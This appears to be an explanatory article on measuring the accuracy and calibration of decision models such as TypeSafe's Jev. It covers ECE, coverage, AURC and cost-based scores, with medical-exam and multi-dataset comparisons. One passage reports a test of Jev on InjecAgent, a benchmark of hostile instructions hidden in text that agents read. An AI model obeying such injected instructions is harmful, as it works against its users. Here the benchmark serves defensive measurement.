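# Calibration and accuracy in testing language models that choose among fixed answers

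## Models that choose from listed answers, and why accuracy is not enough

A decision model is an AI model that answers questions by choosing from a list instead of writing text. The software that calls it sends a text and one or more questions, each with its own set of permitted answers, and the model returns a probability for every permitted answer. A finance program might use one to decide whether to pay, hold or reject an invoice, and a help desk might use one to pick the team that should deal with a complaint. These programs then act, often without human supervision. The probabilities let them act on the confident answers and send the doubtful ones to a person or a stronger model.

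Software can also get such answers by older methods. A company with labelled examples can train a conventional classifier, while one without them usually asks a chat model and extracts the answer from the reply. Developers can force that reply into a fixed format, but Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, point out that a well-formed answer still lacks a meaningful probability. When chat models state their confidence in words, they tend to overstate it. Developers can instead compute the likelihood that the model assigns to each option, but training on human preferences can make those numbers even less reliable than the stated confidence. Researchers call the method of getting a probability out of a model its readout. A decision model has a native readout, meaning that it outputs the probabilities directly.

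### One request to Jev

TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company, released the decision model Jev in early access on 15 September 2026. Its founder, Diogo Almeida, had worked at OpenAI on the training methods behind ChatGPT. He calls such models "System One models", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive judgement.

A request to Jev consists of a *state*, which is the text or data to judge, and a set of questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the opening page of the product's documentation, lists three question types. A Choice picks one option from a list, a Score places the state on an ordered scale, and a Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. PromptQL's *How Can Jev Route Customer Support Issues to Teams?* retells an example of TypeSafe's in which one request about a support ticket uses all three. Suppose the ticket reads: "You charged me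 twice for March and nobody answers my emails. I need the money back before Friday." With invented numbers, the exchange could look like this:

| Type | Question | Permitted answers | Returned probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which team should take the ticket? | billing, technical, account, other | 0.91, 0.02, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Score | How frustrated is the customer? | 1 calm, 2 irritated, 3 angry, 4 furious | 0.05, 0.20, 0.55, 0.20 |
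| Noul | Is the ticket urgent? | yes or no | 0.83 for yes |

For the Choice, Jev also returns the selected option, here billing. For the Score, it returns the average level weighted by probability, here 2.90. A Choice can have up to 255 options and a Score can have 2 to 10 levels, and the developer can add a sentence to each option or level describing when it applies. Jev answers all the questions in a request in parallel and independently, so the answer about frustration doesn't affect the answer about urgency.

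Choice and Score answers come with a further number in a field named "confidence", and it is easy to misread. It is not the probability of the selected answer. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, give the formula from TypeSafe's documentation: with $K$ options and a highest probability of $p_{\max}$, the field holds

$$\frac{K\,p_{\max}-1}{K-1}.$$

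The formula gives 0 when the probability is spread evenly over all options and 1 when the model is completely certain. In the ticket example it gives (4 × 0.91 − 1)/3 = 0.88. A developer who requires 0.9 in this field is therefore requiring a probability of at least 0.925 when there are four options, and 0.95 when there are two. Studies of calibration mostly use the probability of the selected answer, which is 0.91 in the example, and from here on *confidence* means that probability. For a Noul, it is the larger of the probabilities of yes and no, so a returned value of 0.04 is a "no" with confidence 0.96.

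*Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence on such models, reports that Jev's probabilities have two decimals and run from 0.01 to 1.00, with no zeros in 2.4 million answers. Jev's answers are also not perfectly repeatable. In one test, 4 of 510 labels changed when the same requests were sent again. Almost all outside measurements are of version 1.13. Version 1.14 has since added a question type that locates a target in an image, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a conference page about Almeida's talk.

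TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. Competitors followed within weeks, six of them by 1 October 2026 according to the newsletter AI Central. Fastino Labs released a small model for ordinary processors on 24 September. Liquid AI released a hosted model called d1 on 29 September, the same day OpenAI previewed a Decisions API, which restricts its cheapest GPT-6 model, Luna, to questions with a finite set of answers. Cloudflare, Perplexity and AWS released decision models on 1 October. Cloudflare and Perplexity published their models' weights, but OpenAI and Liquid AI did not. Smaller developers have also built copies of Jev's interface on open language models, and two of these copies, Laya and Kev, appear in many of the evaluations.

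### What TypeSafe claims about the probabilities

The case for the product rests on its probabilities, which are harder for a customer to check than its speed or price. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) argues that a model which gets a task right 95% of the time still cannot automate it unless its output also shows which answers belong to the other 5%. He states that Jev does this, and he defines "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". AI Engineer describes a stricter goal for TypeSafe's training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, which is that answers with a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. A model can meet Almeida's definition and still miss the 80% goal by a wide margin.

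TypeSafe has published little that would establish how accurate or well calibrated Jev is. *Typed Decision Models* notes that the company has not disclosed the architecture, the training data or the reward used in training, and that it reports no results on public benchmarks. Its launch evaluation compared Jev with the average answer of two frontier models, which @IT's *ハルシネーション排除、最大200倍高速*, a Japanese trade report, identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Agreement with two other models is weak evidence of calibration, because a model that resembles them would score perfectly even on questions where both are confidently wrong. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) records that the documentation describes the probabilities as "optimized against outcomes", but the documentation does not state how precise they are.

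Almeida also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true in the narrow sense that Jev cannot return an answer that is missing from the list, but it can still pick the wrong one. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* mentions misclassification, adversarial inputs and a tendency to respond to the literal wording of a question instead of its meaning.

TypeSafe published a list of Jev's known weaknesses at launch. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* summarises part of it: Jev does not count reliably, and it loses accuracy on questions that take several steps of inference and when irrelevant material builds up in the state. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) adds arithmetic and comparing dates. TypeSafe advises customers to leave calculation to ordinary code and to break broad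 questions into narrow ones. For automation, customers also need to know whether Jev's confidence drops where its accuracy drops. If Jev miscounts a total with confidence 0.55, the mistake does no harm because the program will pass it to a person. If the confidence is 0.97, the program will accept the mistake without review.

### Accepting and escalating answers

The program accepts the selected answer if the confidence is at or above a threshold, and otherwise escalates the question to a person or another model. In the notation of Rafe and Das, the model returns probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ for the $K$ options, and the selected answer is the option with the highest probability. The confidence is $c=\max_k p_k$, and the program accepts the answer when $c$ is at least the threshold $\tau$. Rafe and Das trace the idea to Chow's 1970 work on balancing errors against abstentions. In an example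 from Tom's Hardware, a shop's program asks whether a customer wants a refund and goes ahead if the answer is yes with a confidence above 85%.

Whether 85% is a good threshold depends on the quality of the numbers. Several measures describe different aspects of that quality.

*Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. It counts every error once, whatever the confidence attached to it.

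*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 are right, as are about 60% of those with confidence 0.6. A *reliability diagram* shows this by grouping answers into bins of similar confidence and plotting one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

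The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. If bin $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ answers, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Expected calibration error is the average vertical distance from the diagonal of a reliability diagram, with bins that contain more answers counting for more. The best score is zero. The result depends somewhat on how the evaluator draws the bins; Deußer and colleagues use fifteen of equal width.

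*Coverage* and *selective risk* describe what happens once a threshold is in place. Coverage is the share of all questions whose answers the program accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted answers:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: c_i\ge\tau\}}{N},\qquad \mathrm{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: c_i\ge\tau \text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\#\{i: c_i\ge\tau\}}.$$

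A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, ideally, risk. Evaluators often set a maximum risk and measure the coverage. "Coverage at 5% risk" is the largest share of questions that some threshold accepts while no more than 5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Tech Trenches reports a result from an engineer's private test of Jev on 1,105 items from InjecAgent, a test set of hostile instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. With a threshold of 0.90, coverage was 41.1%, or about 454 accepted answers, and none of these were wrong. The remaining 651 or so items would have gone to somebody else. This is a good result, but the true error rate on accepted answers could still be as high as roughly 0.7%, by the usual 95% bound for independent cases.

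### Three models with the same accuracy

Three imaginary models, A, B and C, each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 800 right, so all three have an accuracy of 80%.

Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. Model B gives 600 answers a confidence of 0.99, and 594 of them are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.515, and 206 of them are right. Model C separates its answers into the same two groups as B, with the same number right in each, but gives the 600 a confidence of 0.999 and the 400 a confidence of 0.95.

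Start with calibration. All of A's answers fall into one bin with confidence 0.80 and accuracy 800/1,000 = 0.80, and the ECE is zero. B's is zero as well: 594/600 is 0.99 and 206/400 is 0.515. On a reliability diagram A is a single point on the diagonal and B is two. C is overconfident in both groups, slightly among the 600 and badly among the 400:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_C = 0.6\times|0.99-0.999| + 0.4\times|0.515-0.95| = 0.0054+0.174\approx 0.18.$$

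Now let a program accept answers, with an owner who tolerates 5% errors.

| Model | ECE | Accepted at threshold 0.9 | Accepted at threshold 0.99 | Coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | none | none | 0% |
| B | 0 | 600, with 1% errors | 600, with 1% errors | 60% |
| C | 0.18 | 1,000, with 20% errors | 600, with 1% errors | 60% |

A is perfectly calibrated but useless for this purpose. Any threshold up to 0.80 accepts all its answers, 20% of which are wrong, and any higher threshold accepts none. The 0.80 matches A's accuracy over all the questions but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Anybody can build such a model by measuring an existing model's accuracy and attaching that figure to every answer, which is reason enough to distrust a low ECE reported without a second measure.

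With B, the program can handle 600 questions alone and make six mistakes. The other 400 go to a person, who will confirm B's answer in 206 cases, but B's output doesn't show which ones.

C is dangerous if its owner chooses the wrong threshold. An owner who trusts its confidence scores and sets the threshold at 0.9 expects an error rate well below 10%, and the average confidence of 0.979 suggests about 2%. But the program accepts all 1,000 answers, and 200 of them are wrong. With a threshold of 0.99, C performs exactly as B does. The owner could discover this only by testing C on questions with known answers, because the scores don't show that answers given 0.95 confidence are right only half the time. Calibration is useful in practice because when confidence is calibrated, as B's is, the expected error rate among accepted answers is one minus their average confidence, and the owner can choose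 a threshold from that. PromptQL advises its readers to set thresholds from their own test results rather than use a default, which guards against models like C.

C is also easy to correct. With a few hundred labelled examples, its owner would learn that answers given 0.999 confidence are right about 99% of the time and those given 0.95 about half the time, and could replace the confidences with those rates. This is called recalibration, and it turns C into B. It doesn't help A, which gives every answer the same confidence, because it would only replace that number with another. Unlike A, B and C show *discrimination*, meaning that they tend to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is 0.86 for both B and C and 0.50 for A, which is no better than chance.

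Almeida's phrase linking higher confidence to higher accuracy describes discrimination. C fits that description because its accuracy is 99% in its more confident group and 51.5% in its less confident group. A exactly meets the 80% goal that AI Engineer describes, but C misses it.

The *Brier score* comes closest to covering both properties in a single number. In its simplest form it is the average of $(c_i-y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower is better. A scores 0.160, B 0.106 and C 0.182. B rightly comes out best, but A beats C, although A can automate nothing and C can automate as much as B. This happens because the score equals a fixed part that depends only on accuracy, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, a decomposition that Rafe and Das attribute to Murphy (1973). For B this is 0.160 + 0 − 0.054, and for C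 it is 0.160 + 0.076 − 0.054. C gets the same credit as B, but its miscalibration penalty is larger than that credit, and relabelling would remove the penalty. The Brier score is a fair summary of the probabilities as they stand, but it does not show which fault caused a bad score or whether that fault is easy to fix.

Accuracy, calibration and discrimination are therefore separate properties, and a model can have any of them without the others. Real models show this less clearly. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, includes a question about which queue a support ticket belongs in, and two versions of Laya answered it with accuracies of 0.854 and 0.874. At 5% risk, the less accurate version had a coverage of 0.15 and the other 0.67. A help desk would therefore still handle 85% of its tickets by hand with the first version and 33% with the second, although their accuracies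 differ by only two percentage points. The less accurate version was also worse calibrated, with an error of 0.194 against 0.106 on a smoothed variant of the ECE. This cannot have caused the gap in coverage, because coverage at a fixed risk depends only on how confidence ranks the right and wrong answers, and stretching or shrinking the confidence values does not change their order. The gap arose because the less accurate version ranked too many of its wrong answers near the top.

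## Medical examination questions: better calibration without more accepted answers

Better calibration does not necessarily let a program accept more of a model's answers. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared Jev 1.13 with GPT-6 Sol, a general OpenAI model that can reason in text before it answers. On medical examination questions, Jev's confidence was much closer to its accuracy than GPT-6 Sol's. But accepting about half of each model's answers led to no fewer errors with Jev than with GPT-6 Sol.

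The comparison uses three sets of questions. MetaMedQA has 1,373 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination, each with four ordinary answers plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". PubMedQA has 500 research questions, which the model answers with yes, no or maybe after reading an abstract without its conclusions. DiagnosisArena-MCQ has 915 cases from published case reports, each with four possible diagnoses. Its makers removed the cases that language models solved easily and based the wrong options on mistakes by reasoning models. A further set of 34 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* was too small to measure calibration.

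Both models received the same instruction, text and options, with no worked examples. Jev answered each item as a single Choice question, although TypeSafe recommends splitting items into narrower questions. GPT-6 Sol ran with medium reasoning, its default, and again with none; the figures below are for medium unless noted otherwise. GPT-6 Sol had to state an answer and a probability for every option in a fixed format, whereas Jev's probabilities are native. This difference matters for calibration because, for the same PubMedQA answers, given without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol's expected calibration error was 0.140 with stated probabilities and 0.228 with probabilities computed from token likelihoods.

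Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho call their findings preliminary. They ran each model only once, so they still want a test of whether the results hold from run to run, as well as independent replication and a clinical check of the answer keys. *Typed Decision Models* cites a test in which at most 1.33% of Jev's answers changed between two identical runs. At that rate, at most about 18 of its answers would change on MetaMedQA. GPT-6 Sol answered 109 more questions correctly than Jev did, so a second run is unlikely to reverse that result, though it could affect the smaller differences. The models may also have seen the public questions and their answers in training.

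### Comparing the models at equal coverage

On MetaMedQA, Jev answered 1,027 questions correctly (74.8%) and GPT-6 Sol answered 1,136 (82.7%). Jev's average confidence was 0.811, about 6 percentage points above its accuracy, and GPT-6 Sol's was 0.973, about 15 points above. Their expected calibration errors, 0.063 and 0.146, match these gaps. The error would be larger than the gap if a model were overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, so both models were overconfident across practically the whole range.

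GPT-6 Sol's confidence was especially misleading between 0.8 and 0.9, where only 41.1% of its answers were right. GPT-6 Sol also gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 180 of its 237 wrong answers, compared with 48 of 346 for Jev. The first two rows of this table show the results a program would get at a threshold of 0.9.

| Model and threshold | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Accuracy of accepted | Escalated |
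|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, 0.9 | 726 (52.9%) | 48 | 93.4% | 647 |
| GPT-6 Sol, 0.9 | 1,280 (93.2%) | 180 | 85.9% | 93 |
| GPT-6 Sol, stricter threshold | 725 (52.8%) | about 42 | 94.2% | 648 |

Jev makes fewer accepted errors in the first two rows, but it also leaves seven times as many questions to a person. Almost any model makes fewer accepted errors if it escalates nearly half of its questions. In the third row, a stricter threshold lowers GPT-6 Sol's coverage to about Jev's level, and its accepted answers are then at least as accurate as Jev's. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol reached 94.8% accuracy at 50.9% coverage, while Jev reached 93.9% at 49.7%. These differences are too small to show that GPT-6 Sol is better at that coverage, but they don't show an advantage for Jev either.

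A single threshold of 0.9 compares the models unfairly because their scales differ. It excludes almost half of Jev's answers but only 7% of GPT-6 Sol's. The same problem can arise within one model. Jev's separate "confidence" field, which TypeSafe derives from the probabilities, ranks the answers almost identically to the probabilities themselves, but on DiagnosisArena a threshold of 0.5 accepts 85.4% of answers when applied to the probability and 62.0% when applied to the confidence field.

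Models can be compared at equal coverage, by counting errors when each leaves the same amount of work to humans, or at equal risk, by measuring the human work left when each has the same error rate. Either is fairer than using one threshold for every model, because each model gets a threshold that suits its own scale. Both methods need questions with known answers to find those thresholds.

GPT-6 Sol could match Jev because it made fewer errors to begin with, 237 compared with Jev's 346. At a coverage of about 53%, Jev's threshold excluded 298 of its errors (86%), while GPT-6 Sol's stricter threshold excluded about 195 (82%). Jev was therefore slightly better at separating its errors from its right answers.

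### AUROC and AURC

Which model did better on MetaMedQA depends on which of two common measures is used. AUROC, the measure of discrimination from the previous section, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. *Operadic consistency* (2026), a study of reasoning failures in language models, notes that AUROC does not depend on overall accuracy. Jev scored 0.845 and GPT-6 Sol 0.801, a difference of 0.044 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.074).

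AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, does depend on accuracy. To calculate it, an evaluator ranks the $n$ answers from most to least confident, finds the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on up to all $n$, and averages these rates:

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{errors among the }k\text{ most confident answers}}{k}.$$

A lower AURC is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected selective risk when someone picks the coverage at random. If a model's confidence is unrelated to its errors, its AURC is close to its error rate, which is 0.252 for Jev and 0.173 for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol had the better AURC, at 0.070 compared with 0.087 for Jev, and the confidence interval for the difference was 0.005 to 0.029.

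AUROC and AURC can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model gets six of ten questions right and is least confident in its four errors. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, and its AURC is (1/7 + 2/8 + 3/9 + 4/10)/10 = 0.113. Another model gets nine right and ranks its only error eighth in confidence. Its AUROC is 7/9 = 0.78, because two right answers rank below the error, but its AURC is better, at (1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10)/10 = 0.034. Most users would prefer the second model, although its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

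The two models' different answers are another reason not to read much into Jev's higher AUROC. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) argue in *ECUASn* that neither AUROC nor expected calibration error should be compared between models that give different answers, because each model's confidence is tested on its own set of right and wrong answers, and one set may be easier than the other. On MetaMedQA, questions whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer" caused 148 of GPT-6 Sol's 237 errors but only 145 of Jev's 346. Many of Jev's other errors were on questions that GPT-6 Sol got right, and such errors may be easier to flag with low confidence.

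### Corrections to AURC

Even a perfect ranking cannot bring AURC to zero if the model makes errors, because the errors must enter once coverage is high enough. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, therefore subtract the best AURC possible at the model's error rate $r$, which is approximately

$$\mathrm{AURC}^{*}=r+(1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

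They call the remainder excess AURC. On MetaMedQA, the best possible AURC is 0.035 for Jev and 0.016 for GPT-6 Sol, leaving excess AURC of 0.052 for Jev and 0.054 for GPT-6 Sol. By this measure, the models rank their answers about equally well, and GPT-6 Sol's better AURC comes from its higher accuracy.

Whether an evaluator should remove the effect of accuracy depends on the purpose. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a replication of earlier work on detecting wrong answers, compares AURC only between confidence signals for the same set of answers, because the error rate limits the values AURC can take. This is the right precaution for a researcher who wants the best confidence signal for one model. A hospital choosing between two models wants to know how many wrong answers it would accept as correct from each, which depends partly on the model's accuracy.

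*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) raises the more serious objection that AURC and excess AURC both give too much weight to errors at the top of the confidence ranking. If the most confident answer is wrong, the error rate is 100% for the first answer, at least 50% for the first two, at least 33% for the first three and so on, and AURC averages all of these rates. In a set the size of MetaMedQA, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in the middle.

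Traub and colleagues found a case where this reversed a comparison. They compared two methods of scoring image classifiers' confidence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking, yet the other scored better on AURC. Four highly confident errors out of 446, on images with ambiguous or wrong labels, caused the reversal. The same could happen with medical questions, because Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used the answer keys as published, and a mistake in the key can cause a confident right answer to be counted as an error.

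Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted errors by all questions instead of by the accepted ones. They call this the generalised risk, and its average over all levels of coverage is the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve, or AUGRC. An error in first place then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. With accuracy $a$, AUGRC follows directly from AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

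The first term reflects how well confidence ranks the answers, and the second is the part that would remain even if the ranking were perfect. On MetaMedQA, the terms are 0.029 and 0.032 for Jev, which gives an AUGRC of 0.061, and 0.028 and 0.015 for GPT-6 Sol, which gives 0.043. At a randomly chosen coverage, about 6.1% of all questions would therefore be accepted errors with Jev and 4.3% with GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol still does better on this corrected measure, so its advantage does not come from the weight AURC gives to a few confident errors.

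All of these areas average over coverage levels that a user may never choose. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) adds a measure tied to actual use. It sets a target error rate, tunes the threshold to meet it, and records how far the error rate on the test questions is from the target.

### Diagnostic cases and research abstracts

The other two sets show how much the comparison depends on the task. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published figures, using the formulas of Geifman and colleagues and of Traub and colleagues.

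| Set and model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA, Jev | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.845 | 0.087 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| PubMedQA, Jev | 78.4% | 0.141 | 0.766 | 0.109 | 0.084 | 0.063 |
| PubMedQA, GPT-6 Sol | 78.2% | 0.141 | 0.732 | 0.126 | 0.100 | 0.069 |
| DiagnosisArena, Jev | 59.8% | 0.105 | 0.645 | 0.303 | 0.208 | 0.166 |
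| DiagnosisArena, GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.768 | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.049 |

On DiagnosisArena, Jev's confidence does little to identify its errors. At a threshold of 0.8, coverage is 34.3% and the accepted answers are 74.5% accurate. Raising the threshold to 0.9 halves coverage to 17.3% but improves accuracy only to 75.9%, so the program would accept about 158 diagnoses, of which about 38 would be wrong. At the same threshold, GPT-6 Sol accepts 71.1% of the cases with 91.1% accuracy. The two models' expected calibration errors, 0.105 and 0.084, do not reflect this gap, and the difference between them is not statistically significant. Recalibration could bring Jev's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but it could not create a group of answers that are safe to accept.

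Reasoning explains little of the gap between Jev and GPT-6 Sol, which still got 79.2% of the cases right without reasoning. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho suggest that Jev may have less medical knowledge or may be worse at combining the parts of a long case description, but their design cannot distinguish between these explanations. Laboratory values may also have contributed, because TypeSafe lists numerical content among Jev's weaknesses. The selection of cases and wrong answers in DiagnosisArena could have favoured either model.

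Jev and GPT-6 Sol performed almost equally well on PubMedQA. The difference in accuracy was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 2.6. At a threshold of 0.9, Jev accepted 76.8% of the questions at 87.8% accuracy, compared with 74.2% at 86.0% for GPT-6 Sol. Jev's AURC was slightly better, but the interval for that difference almost reaches zero. Both models chose "maybe" for only about a quarter of the questions where it was correct. Price could be the deciding factor here, since the 500 questions cost $0.015 with Jev and $0.93 with GPT-6 Sol. Each question can be answered from a single short text, the kind of task Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho consider most promising for Jev.

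### Setting a threshold without labelled data

The comparisons at equal coverage assume that each user can find the right threshold for each model. Many users have no labelled questions with which to find it and will trust the model's stated confidence. Calibration matters a great deal to them, but neither AURC nor AUGRC measures it, because both use confidence only to rank the answers.

Estienne and colleagues regard this as a major flaw and propose to measure costs instead. Let an accepted error cost 1 and an escalation cost $\gamma$. The average cost per question is then

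$$\text{risk}\times\text{coverage}+\gamma\,(1-\text{coverage}).$$

If the confidence $c$ is calibrated and an error counts as a loss of 1, accepting an answer has an expected loss of $1-c$. Accepting whenever $1-c$ is at most $\gamma$, the loss from escalating, therefore minimizes the expected loss. A user for whom one error is as bad as ten escalations can set the confidence threshold at 0.9 without any labelled data.

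Because different users have different costs, Estienne and colleagues average over all values of $\gamma$. This gives a family of scores called ECUAS, in which a parameter $n$ sets the weight of each value of $\gamma$. With $n=1$ and a large number of options, the score is the Brier score plus the error rate. With $n=0$, it penalises confident errors most heavily, and they recommend it where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. In one of their tests, recalibrating an image classifier cut its expected calibration error from 0.197 to 0.044 and its normalised ECUAS with $n=0$ from 0.970 to 0.501. AURC did not improve, going from 0.082 to 0.092.

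An evaluation that penalizes errors can also penalize some more than others, which matters in medicine because a wrong dose can do more harm than a wrong definition. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a right answer a value of 1, an error a penalty of $L$ and an unnecessary refusal a penalty of $C_R$. Answering is then worthwhile when the probability of being right is at least $(L-C_R)/(1+L)$. With the paper's refusal penalty of 2, the threshold is 0.5 for an error with a penalty of 5 and 0.94 for one with a penalty of 50, so no single threshold suits both questions. Of the 20 models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate on answerable questions but had a lower overall utility score than less accurate models that refused more often. But half of the 15,000 questions called for a refusal, and language models judged how serious each error would be, so the ranking depends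 heavily on those choices.

The published results at thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 let us test what happens to a user who trusts the confidence scores. The next table gives the total penalty per 1,000 questions, counting an accepted error as 1. The threshold in each column is set from the penalty for an escalation, using the rule of Estienne and colleagues.

| Set and model | Threshold 0.9 (escalation costs 0.1) | Threshold 0.8 (escalation costs 0.2) | Threshold 0.5 (escalation costs 0.5) |
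|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA, Jev | 82 | 129 | 224 |
| MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol | 138 | 160 | 171 |
| PubMedQA, Jev | 117 | 164 | 217 |
| PubMedQA, GPT-6 Sol | 130 | 178 | 218 |
| DiagnosisArena, Jev | 124 | 219 | 390 |
| DiagnosisArena, GPT-6 Sol | 92 | 139 | 174 |
| Escalating everything | 100 | 200 | 500 |

On MetaMedQA, better calibration helps when errors have a high cost. At a threshold of 0.9, Jev's total cost is 82, while GPT-6 Sol's is 138, which is higher than the cost of having a person answer every question. With labelled data, a user could instead give GPT-6 Sol a stricter threshold that accepts its answers to 52.8% of the questions, which would lower its cost to about 78. Jev's better calibration therefore helps a lot, but only if the user cannot make that adjustment. It also stops helping when errors have a low cost. A threshold of 0.5 accepts nearly all of GPT-6 Sol's answers,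 and its higher accuracy then gives it a lower total cost than Jev.

Answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 should be wrong less than 10% of the time, but on the other two sets, PubMedQA and DiagnosisArena, Jev's were wrong 12.2% and 24.1% of the time. On both sets, escalating every question would have been cheaper than using Jev with a threshold of 0.9. The same was true of GPT-6 Sol on PubMedQA, but not on DiagnosisArena.

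Estienne and colleagues accept that their scores may not suit users who set the threshold by experiment and do not need meaningful probabilities. For users who rely on the probabilities, good calibration on one set of medical questions did not carry over to the next. A user needs labelled questions to tell whether a new task resembles MetaMedQA or DiagnosisArena, and could also use those questions to set the threshold.

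## Thirty-seven datasets: what a calibration score depends on

Jev's calibration error on the three medical sets ranged from 0.063 to 0.141, and three sets are too few to show which value is typical. Deußer and colleagues tested the same version, Jev 1.13, on 37 public datasets covering material such as film reviews, customer requests, exam questions, content moderation and legal clauses. They wrote one request template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples from a training or validation split, then kept it fixed. Jev received no worked examples. The evaluation used 346,009 requests, took a little over five hours and cost $9.15.

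Deußer and colleagues sent the same requests to two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Both normally write text, so to get probabilities, the researchers gave each option a one-token code, such as A or B. They computed how likely the model was to produce each code next, then rescaled these likelihoods to add up to 1. Neither model could reason before answering. By each dataset's usual measure, Jev did better than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets and better than Gemma on all of them.

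### One model, several scores

The same answers give very different calibration errors depending on how the evaluator groups them. The figures for Qwen and Gemma in the second row below are calculated from the published results for each dataset.

| Expected calibration error | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice questions, 279,925 answers pooled | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Choice questions, average of 22 datasets | 0.061 | 0.068 | 0.213 |
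| Single Nouls, pooled | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Several Nouls per request, one for each label, pooled | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |
| Average of all 33 datasets with a Choice or Noul | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |

Jev's error is less than half of Qwen's in the first row, but the two are level in the last. Pooling gives each answer the same weight, so large datasets dominate. Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties, supplies 39% of the pooled answers, and Jev's error there is 0.015 compared with Qwen's 0.081. Averaging over datasets gives the 2,000 messages in the Emotion dataset as much weight as Belebele's 109,800 questions.

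Pooling can also hide errors. If a model's confidence is 0.8 on two tasks of equal size, and it is right 90% of the time on one and 70% on the other, each task has an error of 0.1 but the pooled error is zero. Such cancellation explains little of Jev's low pooled score. Weighting the 22 separate errors by dataset size gives 0.033, so most of the drop from 0.061 to 0.028 comes from the weights and only about 0.005 from cancellation. Jev's average confidence exceeded its accuracy on 20 of the 22 datasets, so there were few opposite errors to cancel.

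A customer with a single task can't predict Jev's calibration error from either summary. The error was 0.03 or less on 11 of the 22 Choice datasets, but it reached 0.165 on AfriXNLI, which tests inference mostly in African languages, and 0.279 on Emotion. It tended to be higher on datasets where accuracy was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.83. This is a problem for automation, because reliable confidence matters most on tasks where the model makes many errors.

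Part of that correlation is arithmetic. If a model is overconfident throughout, its calibration error cannot exceed its error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 1. Jev got 1.2% wrong on ARC, a set of school science questions, so overconfidence could add at most 0.012 to its calibration error. On Emotion it got 41.5% wrong, so the limit was 0.415. A low calibration error on an easy task can therefore hide a serious fault. Jev's calibration error was 0.019 on IMDB's film reviews and 0.014 on C-Eval, a Chinese exam set. On IMDB, 3.5% of the answers were wrong, and the average confidence may have implied as few as 1.6%. On C-Eval, 16.1% were wrong, and the average confidence implied between 14.7% and 17.5%. A customer who used the confidence to predict the number of errors could be off by about half on IMDB, but by only about a tenth on C-Eval.

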